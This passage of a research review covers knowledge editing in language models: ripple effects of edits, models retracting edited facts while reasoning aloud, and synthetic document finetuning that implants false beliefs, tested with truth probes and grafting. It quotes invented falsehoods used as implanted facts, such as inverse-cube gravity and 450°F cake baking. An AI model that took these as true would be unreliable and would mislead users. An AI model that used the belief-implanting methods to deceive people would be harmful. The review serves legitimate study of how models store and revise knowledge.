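CaKE therefore adds two types of practice question to the usual paraphrases. Suppose an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. One type describes three people in clothes of different colours, with the edited person in green, and asks for the citizenship of the person in green (Japan). The other type describes a book that mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page mentions the edited person's country.

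On one version of MQuAKE, Llama-3-8B's reported score on multi-hop questions was 57.3 percent with CaKE and 27.6 percent with plain fine-tuning. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference on GPT-J, 56.3 against 9.8 percent. In the same paper, CaKE also did better overall on GPT-2 Large, but it scored lower than fine-tuning on two-hop questions, 37.0 against 39.4 percent. None of these scores separates questions whose answer is the new object from those that use it as a bridge.

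On bridge questions alone, CaKE scored 27, 34 and 31 percent on Shi's three models, about the same as fine-tuning. It seems to help more when the new object is the answer and the question doesn't name the edited subject. On RippleEdits questions of that kind, it raised accuracy from 76 to 96 percent on Qwen2.5 and from 79 to 100 percent on Qwen3, but not on Llama-3. Each model had at most 40 such questions.

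The practice questions may explain why. The clothing question trains the model to answer "Japan" when given an indirect description, which is what those RippleEdits questions require. The book question uses Japan as a bridge, but the second fact is in the prompt, so the model can learn to match the word "Japan" to a page number without learning to retrieve any fact it has already stored about the country.

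This could also reconcile two measurements that seem to conflict. In an example from Yao and colleagues, the signal for the bridge entity's name at the end of the question was stronger after CaKE than after AlphaEdit or MEMIT, but Shi found that CaKE left the state at the bridge position no closer to the new entity than fine-tuning did. A model can have a strong signal for the word "Japan" without having a state from which it can retrieve Japan's capital.

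Training on questions that draw on the model's own knowledge helped only slightly more. Shi tested a method in which the model writes multi-hop questions about the new object and learns from answers it gives with the new fact in the prompt. The method scored 34 to 38 percent on bridge questions. Adding LEGIBLE's extra losses to CaKE's data raised the score to between 57 and 64 percent.

Changing which weights the training can adjust may also help an edited fact spread. Zhao and colleagues' editor, MCircKE, trains on the single edited fact but updates only components that matter when the unedited model processes a multi-hop prompt. On GPT-2 Large, it scored 50.4 percent overall, against 35.0 for CaKE and 24.1 for ordinary LoRA. However, it selects those components using a prompt built from the facts in the test chain, so the selection depends on advance information about which consequence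 the test will check.

### Was the first fact ever connected?

The patching results are consistent with both the isolated-facts and missed-connection accounts, because inserting an internal state for Latvia is much like typing "Latvia" into the question. The improvement shows that the model can get from Latvia to Latvian, but not that it ever connected a person's name to a language through that person's country.

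LEGIBLE doesn't answer this objection, because its loss builds the missing link separately for each fact. Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite 120 facts the model already knew, all with the same relation. Accuracy on chains through other facts with that relation rose only from 54 to 56 percent. Shi also looked for a single linear transformation that would turn bridge states into usable ones, but one fitted to half of a set of authors didn't help with the other half. If a general connection existed and were merely blocked, we might expect a repair to carry over from one fact to another.

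Results from the small models that Karmim and colleagues trained support the same conclusion, since those models never learned to combine facts about people they had not practised on. Lin and colleagues argue that a model can learn two single-step tasks through separate features, so the output of one is not linked to the input of the other.

Self-patching partly answers the objection, because the state it inserts comes from the edited model and adds no outside information. But its results depend on a wide search for the best pair of layers. Three other findings are better evidence that real connections existed before the edit.

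AlphaEdit's result on bridge questions is one of them. The method acts at the subject's name, and its loss doesn't cover phrases such as "the country where Lipnitskaya holds citizenship". Yet the state at the end of such phrases moves towards the new entity, and the edited models do almost as well as unedited models with their original facts. The model must already have been able to carry information from the name to the phrase and on to the answer.

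Yao and colleagues looked at questions where that route seemed least likely, because Llama-3 could answer them even without the words stating the first relation. An edit to the first fact should not affect a direct link between the subject and the final answer. But after an edit with AlphaEdit, about 65 percent of the answers changed to the correct new one.

For the third finding, Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on true facts it already knew, then tested it on chains whose second relation had not appeared in that training. The unedited model answered 75 percent of these questions correctly. Plain fine-tuning lowered this to 57 percent, while LEGIBLE, which used the same sentences, raised it to 89 percent. If the model stored the facts in isolation, general damage could explain the drop but not LEGIBLE's gain. The most natural explanation is that the model had a partly working connection, which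 plain fine-tuning weakened and LEGIBLE strengthened.

These connections don't account for all of the unedited models' correct answers. When Shi blocked attention to the bridge position from the early layers onwards, the models lost only 40 to 48 percent of the two-hop answers they had got right. They must have reached the rest another way, perhaps by working out the bridge again at a later token or by using a direct association between the subject and the answer. If they used a direct association, those answers didn't depend on a connection that an edit to the first fact could miss.

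## Letting the edited model reason aloud

Most of the experiments so far required the edited model to answer immediately. Ye and colleagues tested whether old editing methods do better in an ordinary chat, where the model can write down the bridge entity before answering.

### Old editors in current chat models

The edits came from EVOKE, a collection of 1,489 made-up changes to real facts. One edit changes Spike Hughes's origins from London to Philadelphia. The test question is which famous food is associated with the city Hughes comes from, and the answer should now be cheesesteaks. EVOKE has 822 such multi-hop questions.

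Ye and colleagues edited four chat models with four methods, one fact at a time. They entered each question as an ordinary user message and did not ask the model to reason step by step.

Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded each reply from 0 to 5 for *factuality*, meaning how well it reasoned from the new fact. A reply scored 5 if it clearly used the new fact to complete the second step, 3 if it mentioned the new fact but also relied on the old one, and 0 if it relied on the old fact. As a check, people graded 100 replies with the same rubric. Their grades averaged 3.17, against 3.21 for the model judge, and the correlation between the two was 0.88. The table gives average factuality, rescaled to 0–100.

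| | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, ROME raised factuality from 6.4 to 65.8. The unedited scores are low by design, since a reply based on the old fact gets zero. The gain can therefore be attributed to the edit, but a fairer comparison would measure how well an unedited model answers such questions using its original facts.

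Few replies scored in the middle of the scale. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7 percent scored 5 and 24.2 percent scored 0. Ye and colleagues see an all-or-nothing pattern, in which the model either uses the new fact throughout its reasoning or doesn't use it at all. The rubric probably exaggerates this pattern, because any reply that reverts to the old fact scores 0, even if the rest of its reasoning is good.

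They also argue that stronger models compose facts better, since MEMIT's score rises from left to right across the table. But the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scores almost 50 with ROME, and the fine-tuning scores don't follow the same order. ROME and MEMIT tend to produce the new object whenever the subject's name appears. This may help here, because a model that writes "Philadelphia" too readily after "Spike Hughes" will often write the bridge it needs.

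The experiment doesn't show how much of the success is due to the chat format. When the models had to complete a text instead, Ye and colleagues measured how often the new object ("Philadelphia") was more likely than the right answer ("cheesesteaks"). This happened in 30 percent of cases for ROME on Qwen3.5-9B. In the other 70 percent, the right answer was at least as likely as the new object, but a third answer may have been more likely than both, so this figure can't be compared directly with a factuality score.

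### Many models fit the same edit

Ye and colleagues use the statistical idea of *identifiability* to explain why immediate answers so often fail. Data identify a model if only one model fits them, but many different models fit an edit request.

Suppose the request is the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Let *p* be the distribution of text the request asks for, and *P* the edited model's distribution. The edit fits perfectly when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, is zero:

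*KL(p ‖ P) = 0*

The divergence is an average over text that *p* can produce. A question about the tower's country is not in the request, so *p* gives it a probability of zero, and the model's answer to it has no effect on the fit. These three imaginary models therefore fit the edit equally well:

| | "The Eiffel Tower is in …" | "The country where the Eiffel Tower stands is …" | Mismatch with the edit |
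|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Rome | Italy | 0 |
| Model B | Rome | France | 0 |
| Model C | Rome | Rome | 0 |

Settings outside the edit request, such as MEMIT's step size, help determine which of these an editor produces. Edits succeeded with large or small steps, but Ye and colleagues found that MEMIT with small steps interfered less with other facts than even MEMIT-LTI, an editor with three extra constraints meant to prevent that interference.

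A ripple failure is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores knowledge, because an editor could produce Model B from a model with either well-connected knowledge or isolated entries. A successful ripple is more informative if the edit's objective didn't include it, as with AlphaEdit's effect on the bridge state.

The argument shows that an edit doesn't guarantee the model will get its consequences right, but it doesn't rule that out. Pretraining text also leaves out most of the questions people ask, and models still answer many of them correctly.

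Identifiability is separate from the problem of many possible worlds, where it is unclear which consequences should follow from an edit. *EVEDIT* (2024) defines the right consequences relative to a *deduction anchor*, the part of the model's existing knowledge that we assume stays true during the edit. Suppose an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. If the anchor contains "Rome is in Italy", the tower is now in Italy, but if it contains "the Eiffel Tower is in France" instead, Rome is now in France. Choosing an anchor would settle which answer is right, but an objective that covers only the edited sentence would still fit all three models.

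### What a written bridge shows

Ye and colleagues argue that a chat model can avoid the identifiability problem by composing facts it already has. In simplified notation, the answer to a two-hop question is

*answer = φ₂(φ₁(subject))*

The edit supplies *φ₁*, which maps Spike Hughes to Philadelphia. In pretraining, the model learned *φ₂*, which maps Philadelphia to cheesesteaks, and in its later training as a chatbot it learned to apply one mapping after another. The edit therefore doesn't have to cover the combined question.

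After a ROME edit, 81.3 percent of Qwen3.5-9B's correct replies gave the first fact and then the second, compared with 75 percent of the unedited model's correct replies.

But a model with completely isolated facts could do the same, because the written word "Philadelphia" would connect the two entries. The high scores are evidence against the shallowest kind of surface edit, since they show that the model can use an edited fact in a question very different from the edit sentence. They don't show that the fact is connected to anything else in the weights.

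Writing out the steps can also help when the question doesn't mention the edited subject. If an edit places Rome in Spain and the question names only the Colosseum, a model that reasons aloud can write "Rome" itself. *EngramEdit*, which stores edits in an added memory, attributes its gains from step-by-step answers to this effect, in which each written step activates the updated entries it needs.

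The more interesting replies gave the final answer before the bridge or never mentioned the bridge. For these, the model must have used the new fact internally or reached the answer some other way. They make up at most 18.7 percent of the correct replies after the ROME edit, since that figure also includes any replies the judge couldn't classify. If "correct" means a score of 5, this is about 11 percent of all the questions.

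Some of those answers may not depend on the edit. In one example that Ye and colleagues present as a success, the edit changes an official language from English to German, and the question asks which language family it belongs to. Both languages are Germanic, so the answer is the same with or without the edit. The researchers also sorted only the correct replies, so we don't know how often a direct answer was wrong. Activation patching on the correct direct answers could show whether the model had formed the new bridge entity before it began to write.

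### Asserting the new fact, then retracting it

Reasoning aloud can also undo an edit. In one reply that scored 0, the edited model first stated the new fact, then withdrew it and answered from the old one.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured how often this happens. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model writes that cricket was created in Australia, continues with "However", and concludes that it was created in England. They count a retraction only if the model asserts the new fact, explicitly denies it, and doesn't return to it in its final answer.

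Two kinds of prompt tested each edit. One asked about the edited fact directly and told the model to think step by step. The other offered the old and new answers as options and also asked the model to talk about the subject. An edit counted as retracted if the model took back the new fact in any reply, but only if it had stated that fact when asked directly. The table gives retraction rates, in percent, for edits from MQuAKE's two-hop cases. It also gives accuracy on the two-hop questions, which the models answered step by step as well. AdaLoRA is a form of fine-tuning, and EMMET is a version of ROME for many edits at once.

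| | Llama-3.1-8B: retracted | Llama-3.1-8B: two-hop accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B: retracted | Qwen2.5-7B: two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaLoRA | 47.3 | 19.8 | 29.2 | 9.0 |
| MEMIT | 24.2 | 10.3 | 29.4 | 31.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 | 14.0 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| EMMET | 22.9 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 34.0 |
| WISE | 19.3 | 35.0 | 74.5 | 7.8 |
| CaKE | 14.3 | 69.3 | 28.6 | 87.8 |

The multiple-choice prompts include the old answer, so priming may account for some of the retractions. On the direct questions alone, which don't include it, retraction rates for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 4.1 to 29.3 percent. So at least some old facts return even when the prompt doesn't mention them, as the surface-edit account predicts.

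Retractions don't explain most of the differences in two-hop accuracy. The Qwen2.5-7B models edited with CaKE and AlphaEdit retracted almost equally often, but the CaKE model's accuracy was nearly three times as high.

To test whether damage from editing causes the retractions, Li and colleagues made an unedited model begin its reply with the new answer. Qwen2.5-7B retracted it in 95.6 percent of cases. The researchers conclude that the conflict is inherent in overwriting isolated facts. However, an unedited model that corrects a false statement is simply drawing on its training. The control may be more useful as a baseline for the surface-edit account. If an edit only forced the model to write the new word once, edited models should retract it about as often as the unedited one. With most editing methods, Qwen2.5-7B retracted it less than a third as often, so the edits must do something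 more, although that could be as simple as making the new word more likely throughout the reply.

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, found a much larger effect with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They edited 38 facts together and asked about the edited facts themselves. After ROME edits, the model was right 90.3 percent of the time when it answered immediately, but only 5.3 percent when it reasoned first. After AlphaEdit edits, its accuracy fell from 96.5 to 17.5 percent. Accuracy fell less for Llama 3.1 70B, which writes shorter reasoning, from 98.2 to 49.1 percent with AlphaEdit.

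This is almost the opposite of what Ye and colleagues found, possibly because they made only one edit at a time. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that edits can cause large changes along directions in which hidden states normally vary very little, and that these changes accumulate. But when Li and colleagues made 90 edits together in Llama-3.1-8B, using either AlphaEdit or MEMIT, its score on maths word problems changed by less than one point. General damage from a few dozen edits therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole collapse. Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to return to the old fact.

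A model can reject an edit because of evidence in the prompt, not only because of knowledge that the edit left in place. *CRANE* (2026) studies models that reason about images, and finds that they may reject a correctly stored edit because it contradicts the image in the prompt.

### Background stories and bare facts

If a model retracts a new fact because it conflicts with the rest of its stored knowledge, an explanation of why the fact changed might make retraction less likely. When Li and colleagues added such an explanation to the prompt in their control experiment, the retraction rate fell from 95.6 to 6.6 percent.

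Gao and colleagues used explanations in training. For each new fact, they had a language model write a background story in the form of a news article. In one, Google's parent company restructures and moves Google's headquarters to New York. Training then takes three steps:

1. The unedited model writes questions that require both the new fact and something it already knows.
2. A *teacher*, the same model with the story in its prompt, answers them.
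3. A *student* copy learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, usually without seeing the story.

The student learns either from the teacher's final answers alone or from both the answers and the teacher's written reasoning. The researchers also ran the whole procedure with a bare statement of each fact instead of the story.

They tested Qwen3-32B on 341 facts from MQuAKE, after removing the most illogical edits, and on FictBio, a new set of 38 plausible changes such as a new prime minister. The table shows percent accuracy on multi-hop questions.

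| Training target | Reasons aloud in the test? | FictBio: story | FictBio: bare fact | MQuAKE: story | MQuAKE: bare fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | No | 93.8 | 95.2 | 89.0 | 77.0 |
| Answers only | Yes | 94.4 | 81.7 | 43.6 | 16.3 |
| Reasoning and answers | Yes | 89.8 | 0.7 | 83.0 | 4.0 |

The very large gaps in the last row mainly reflect a failure to learn the edited facts themselves, rather than ripple effects. After training on reasoning about bare facts, the model could state only 2.2 percent of the edited MQuAKE facts, compared with 97.9 percent after training with stories. On FictBio, the figures were 10.5 and 100 percent. The teacher often expressed doubt about the bare facts, writing for instance that it had to accept the user's claim even if it was untrue. The student seems to have learned to treat each fact as a user's claim rather than as true.

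The first row is a better test of whether stories help a fact spread, because on MQuAKE the model could state about 98 percent of the edited facts after either kind of training. Stories raised multi-hop accuracy there from 77.0 to 89.0 percent. They did not help on FictBio, although Gao and colleagues say that stories are always beneficial.

The practice questions mattered more. When the training used stories but asked only about the new fact, accuracy on MQuAKE without written reasoning was 36.0 percent, 53 points lower than with multi-hop practice questions. Someone who thinks models store facts in isolation could reply that the practice questions taught many of the consequences directly. The researchers reworded the test questions to differ from the training ones, but the consequences being tested stayed the same.

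FictBio has a harder set of 32 questions that combine two or three new facts. For example, after edits to Google's headquarters and New York's mayor, the model has to name the person who leads the local government of the city where Android's developer has its headquarters. The model trained on stories and answers got 71.9 percent of these questions right without writing any steps, and 99.0 percent when it reasoned aloud. This is far better than Balesni and colleagues' models did with two new facts, perhaps because the bridge here, New York, was already familiar. However, the set is small and includes some yes-or-no questions that a model could get right by guessing.

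On MQuAKE, reasoning aloud had the opposite effect, cutting the same kind of model's accuracy from 89.0 to 43.6 percent. In one case, the model's output stated the edited fact that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it fictional, and reverted to the model's original knowledge. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in questions that the model, with the same weights, had answered correctly without reasoning aloud. These cases are some of the clearest evidence that knowledge surviving an edit can cause a ripple failure.

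Li and colleagues also trained models to absorb explanations, using a method called CODE. It resembles the teacher-and-student training above, but the student learns from text it generates itself. Removing the explanations from CODE's training lowered two-hop accuracy from 67.0 to 14.8 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and from 75.3 to 62.0 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing them also raised the retraction rate from 5.8 to 54.4 percent.

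The models learn the explanations along with the new fact. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B why a fact was true, it gave the reason from the training story for at least 83 percent of the successful MQuAKE edits. The story may have connected the new fact to the model's other knowledge, or the model may have learned the reason as one more separate fact.

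## Training on many documents: does the new fact become part of what the model believes?

Background stories help a new fact survive when a model reasons aloud. Synthetic document finetuning goes much further by training a model on tens of thousands of documents about a single fact. Slocum and colleagues asked to what degree a model trained this way treats the fact like something it learned in pretraining, which they call *belief depth*. "Belief" here refers only to the model's behaviour and what researchers can detect in its hidden states.

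### From one fact to 40,000 documents

One of the test facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers start from a *universe context*, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the fact is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and possible implications.
2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for each type. It writes about 40,000 documents from these ideas, then critiques and revises them.
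3. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to mention the fact in answers to unrelated questions.
4. They fine-tune the model with LoRA to predict the text, much as in pretraining, except that the tag itself doesn't count towards the loss.

Each document is about 500 tokens long, so together they contain roughly 20 million tokens about one fact. The new fact typically began to appear in the model's answers after 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

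The universe context also reduces the problem of many possible worlds, because a long description can specify consequences that a one-sentence edit leaves open. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the length of the year might change, or some mechanism might preserve it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility. (A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end.)

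| Class | Number of facts | Example | What the fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
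| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic knowledge |

The cake fact belongs to the egregious class, partly because it comes with other odd advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla.

The researchers compared document training with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims and turned each claim into an edit.

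### Using the fact in other tasks

Three tests check whether a model uses the fact when the question doesn't mention it:

- **Downstream tasks** ask for a piece of work that involves the fact, such as code for a smart oven.
- **Causal implications** ask about something that follows from it, such as safety rules for the temperatures in commercial bakeries.
- **Fermi estimates** ask for a rough calculation several steps away. A bakery's maintenance budget, for example, depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

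Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer matched the implanted fact or the true one. Prompted and document-trained models often used the implanted fact in all three tests, though much less often in the downstream tasks when the fact was egregious. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to use it.

AlphaEdit may have failed partly because of the kind of fact being edited. A claim such as "the Kansas amendment passed by a narrow margin of 52 to 48 percent" is hard to reduce to a short subject and object. When the researchers kept the context, the subject's hidden state also carried a lot of other information. Without the context, the model couldn't link the separate claims into one story. Adding more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve the results.

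The Fermi scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The judge counts an answer as showing belief only if it states a specific false detail, such as 450°F. The judge marks an answer with no distinguishing detail as ambiguous, and the researchers leave it out of the score. A model that mentioned 450°F in one answer out of ten and gave no temperature in the other nine could therefore score 100 percent.

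The judge also doesn't check whether the estimate itself has changed. One implanted fact is a theory that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. One question asks for the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the theory and estimated $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model didn't use it and estimated $23.4 million. The document-trained model cited the theory's invented researchers and estimated $66 million, but single answers to such an open question could easily differ that much by chance.

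The causal test is stricter because an answer that fits the true fact and mentions no false detail counts against the implanted fact. Good results on that test are therefore harder to explain by selective scoring.

### Challenging the model

To test whether the model would keep asserting the fact when challenged, the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. In other tests, they asked it to find the errors in a passage that contained the fact, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the fact over four turns.

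Document-trained models kept to most of the implanted facts, while prompted models often gave them up. In the Kansas example, even after the warning about false training, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent. The prompted and AlphaEdit models both correctly answered that voters had rejected it.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and prompted it to look for contradictions, using up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. Longer reasoning did not consistently make the implanted facts less common in its answers, and the model switched from one version of a fact to the other partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one reply, it noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. By contrast, the same model mostly abandoned ROME and AlphaEdit edits when Gao and colleagues had it reason aloud, though they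 had edited 38 facts together.

Detailed evidence in the prompt was more effective. When a simulated web search returned the true account, document-trained models gave the implanted answer much less often. A false account had a comparable effect on the unedited model, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the old fact was resurfacing.

### What truth probes detect

Slocum and colleagues also trained linear probes on hidden states from layer 35, using 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. They applied these probes to the implanted fact and the true fact it contradicts. They counted a success only when the probe got both wrong, classifying "cakes bake at 450°F" as true and "cakes bake at 350°F" as false.

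Document training and prompting both produced many such reversals, except for the most egregious facts. A reversal means the old fact no longer looks true inside the model, but it doesn't prove that document training has erased that fact. Prompting also reverses the probe, and a prompted model's weights still hold the old fact. The reversals therefore don't rule out the surface-edit account.

In a harder test, the researchers looked for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a new *adversarial probe* on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Including true implanted facts made it harder for the probe to succeed just by detecting the effects of synthetic training.

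This probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all five dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. Its successes may also reflect something other than disbelief. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal or conventional, and the generated documents use words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

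### Why implausible facts matter

Implanting a plausible fact doesn't require overwriting much existing knowledge. For events after the model's training cutoff, the unedited model often favoured the false version already, because the researchers had chosen surprising real events. Success with these facts is therefore weak evidence that training can replace what a model already knows.

Across the 24 facts, the best predictor of success was the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in two-way multiple-choice questions. For most measures, this probability explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts. Egregiously false facts also needed more varied documents. For one of them, a claim about programmers' comments, belief fell from 80 to 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

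In the gravity example, where the old knowledge is strong, the document-trained model used an inverse-cube law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text stating that law, it correctly identified the law as false. The weights were the same in both cases, so whether the model "believes" the law depends on the task.

The surface-edit account explains this most directly, because the inverse-square law must have survived in some form. The isolated-facts account can also explain it if the model has separate entries for solving problems and for recognising errors.

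On the missed-connection account, all the knowledge connected with the old law supports it. Planets could not keep stable orbits under an inverse-cube law, so a model that applied the new fact consistently would have to abandon much of astronomy. The model's success at finding the error could reflect such connections or simple recall of a familiar formula, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

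The researchers also placed a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This similarly weakened the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little effect on the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Training on chats in which the model was told to *pretend* that the fact was true did keep it from believing the fact once those instructions were gone.

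### Do the documents write in each consequence?

The generated documents may state many of the consequences outright, since the universe context includes implications and 40,000 documents can supply many more. A model trained on them could learn separately that recipes specify 450°F, that commercial ovens run at 450°F and that baking courses teach 450°F. It would then pass many tests of belief depth without inferring any consequences from the new fact.

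One experiment on document variety fits this objection. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context, which worked about as well as varied documents on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. They conclude that varied documents force the model to integrate the fact with its existing knowledge. But varied documents also cover more of the fact's consequences, so the isolated-facts account would predict the same result.

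Three other results favour integration, with different degrees of force:

- AlphaEdit received the clauses of the universe context as separate edits, and the models still couldn't apply the fact elsewhere. Writing in many associations is evidently not enough, at least when each one depends on a subject's name.
- Implanting the inverse-cube law affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Documents about gravity seem less likely to cover this than documents about baking are to cover ovens, although some may have done so.
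- The documents were all in English, but the models gave the implanted facts equally often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Training must have changed something the languages share. Narrow edits in Qin and colleagues' bilingual model rarely crossed from one language to the other.

The third result is the hardest to explain as a set of associations between English words, but it concerns direct questions about the fact, not questions about its consequences.

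A fairer test would remove some consequences from the training material. Researchers could list 40 consequences of baking at 450°F, delete every mention of 20 of them from the universe context and the documents, and test the model on all 40. If its answers changed about equally for both halves, it would have to be deriving the omitted consequences from knowledge it already had. If its answers changed only for the half in the documents, the apparent depth of the edit would come mostly from separate associations.

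O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) come closest to this control in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, though they used short training examples instead of long documents. They taught Qwen3-4B invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. One test question asks whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepts only "no", while lenient grading also accepts a reply that just states the fact. The difference between the two scores measures how often the model states a fact without applying it.

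When training repeated the same statement, the difference was 27.4 percentage points. It fell to 5.4 points when training used 24 different prompts that asked for the fact or restated it. None of these prompts applied the fact to a new situation, so variety seems to help even without examples of what follows from the fact. The difference would also shrink if the model stated the fact less often, so it should be read alongside the strict scores. Most of the test questions require only about one step of reasoning from the fact, while estimating a bakery's maintenance costs requires more.

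Varied training did not make a fact more durable. O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact, then ten more, and tested the first again under strict grading:

| How the model learned the first fact | Accuracy after ten facts taught by repetition | Accuracy after ten facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the first fact survived depended only on how the *later* facts were trained. Part of the reason may be that training on a repeated sentence changes the weights more and so damages earlier facts more. If training the first fact on varied text had tied it more firmly to the model's other knowledge, we might have expected that variety to help it survive.

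### Facts that the model never saw in training

Another way to rule out that a model learned a fact's consequences directly from its training documents is to test a fact that appears in none of them. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model on documents about many false facts, using a method they call *prompt-conditioned* document training. Before each document, they put the relevant fact inside a tag in the system prompt. After training, they put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model questions about it.

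The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers that rely on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. These figures may be slightly high, because an appendix gives about 0.54 at 100 facts and 0.76 at 4,000 for answers that don't cite the prompt.

On causal questions and Fermi estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on 10,000 documents about the fact being tested, except on facts dated after the knowledge cutoff, which it more often attributed to the prompt. It also gave up facts more easily when a user twice insisted that they were wrong.

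So a model can do well on these tests even if no document has stated the fact's consequences. This weakens the objection to Slocum and colleagues' results but doesn't remove it, because the new fact is in the prompt, as with in-context editing, and not in the weights.

Much of the gain also seems to come from the model no longer saying where the fact came from. When the original model went along with a fact in the tag, it almost always mentioned the source. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of new facts after training, but no more than 20 percent of its answers acted on them without citing the prompt. Some of the questions were also easy. One prompt gave the false date for Python and asked how many years separated the founding of Facebook from the creation of Python "based on this account".

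Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly the models' middle-layer states favoured words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, this signal appeared when a false fact was in the tag. After prompt-conditioned training, a false fact in the tag produced no more of the signal than a true one. But the signal was also weaker for false statements outside the tag, so the training may have partly suppressed it in general.

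### Moving an implanted fact to another checkpoint

Document training can also change beliefs about things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained chat models on documents about AI systems with unusual habits, such as a strong concern for animal welfare. The documents described invented companies and products as real. After training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent, and the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, a 53 percent chance, up from 3 percent. The researchers call this *reality drift*.

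Their remedy, *grafting*, uses the fact that a chat model starts out as a base model, which has had pretraining but no training as an assistant. They train the base model on the documents, record the change in its weights, and add that change to the chat model:

*θ(grafted) = θ(chat) + Δ(documents)*

*θ* stands for all of a model's weights, and *Δ* for the change learned on the base model. In the grafted Qwen3-14B, the chance of being real was 25 percent for Harry Potter and 18 percent for the Tyrell Corporation.

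They also implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B. The table shows scores out of 100 for belief in those facts and for general ability. The last column compares the probability the model gives that real things are real with the probability it gives that made-up things are real. It shows the gap between the two averages, in percentage points.

| | Belief in the false facts | General ability | Gap between real and made-up |
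|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited chat model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Documents, trained on the chat model | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| The same, stopped at a similar level of belief to grafting | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

A model can therefore believe the false facts without most of the damage that direct training causes. The damage also makes belief depth harder to measure, because a model that has become readier to treat anything as real may pass some tests for that reason alone. Slocum and colleagues' models were probably less affected, since Nutter and colleagues found that the tag at the start of each document largely removes this drift. A general drift towards "real" also can't explain why truth probes classified the original facts as false.

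Grafting also works across later checkpoints. In OLMo-3-32B, an update learned before any assistant training kept most of its effect when grafted onto each later version of the model, and it did little damage to the model's ability to tell what is real. Updates learned at later stages did much more damage. Nutter and colleagues infer that the implanted knowledge is largely independent of what assistant training changes.

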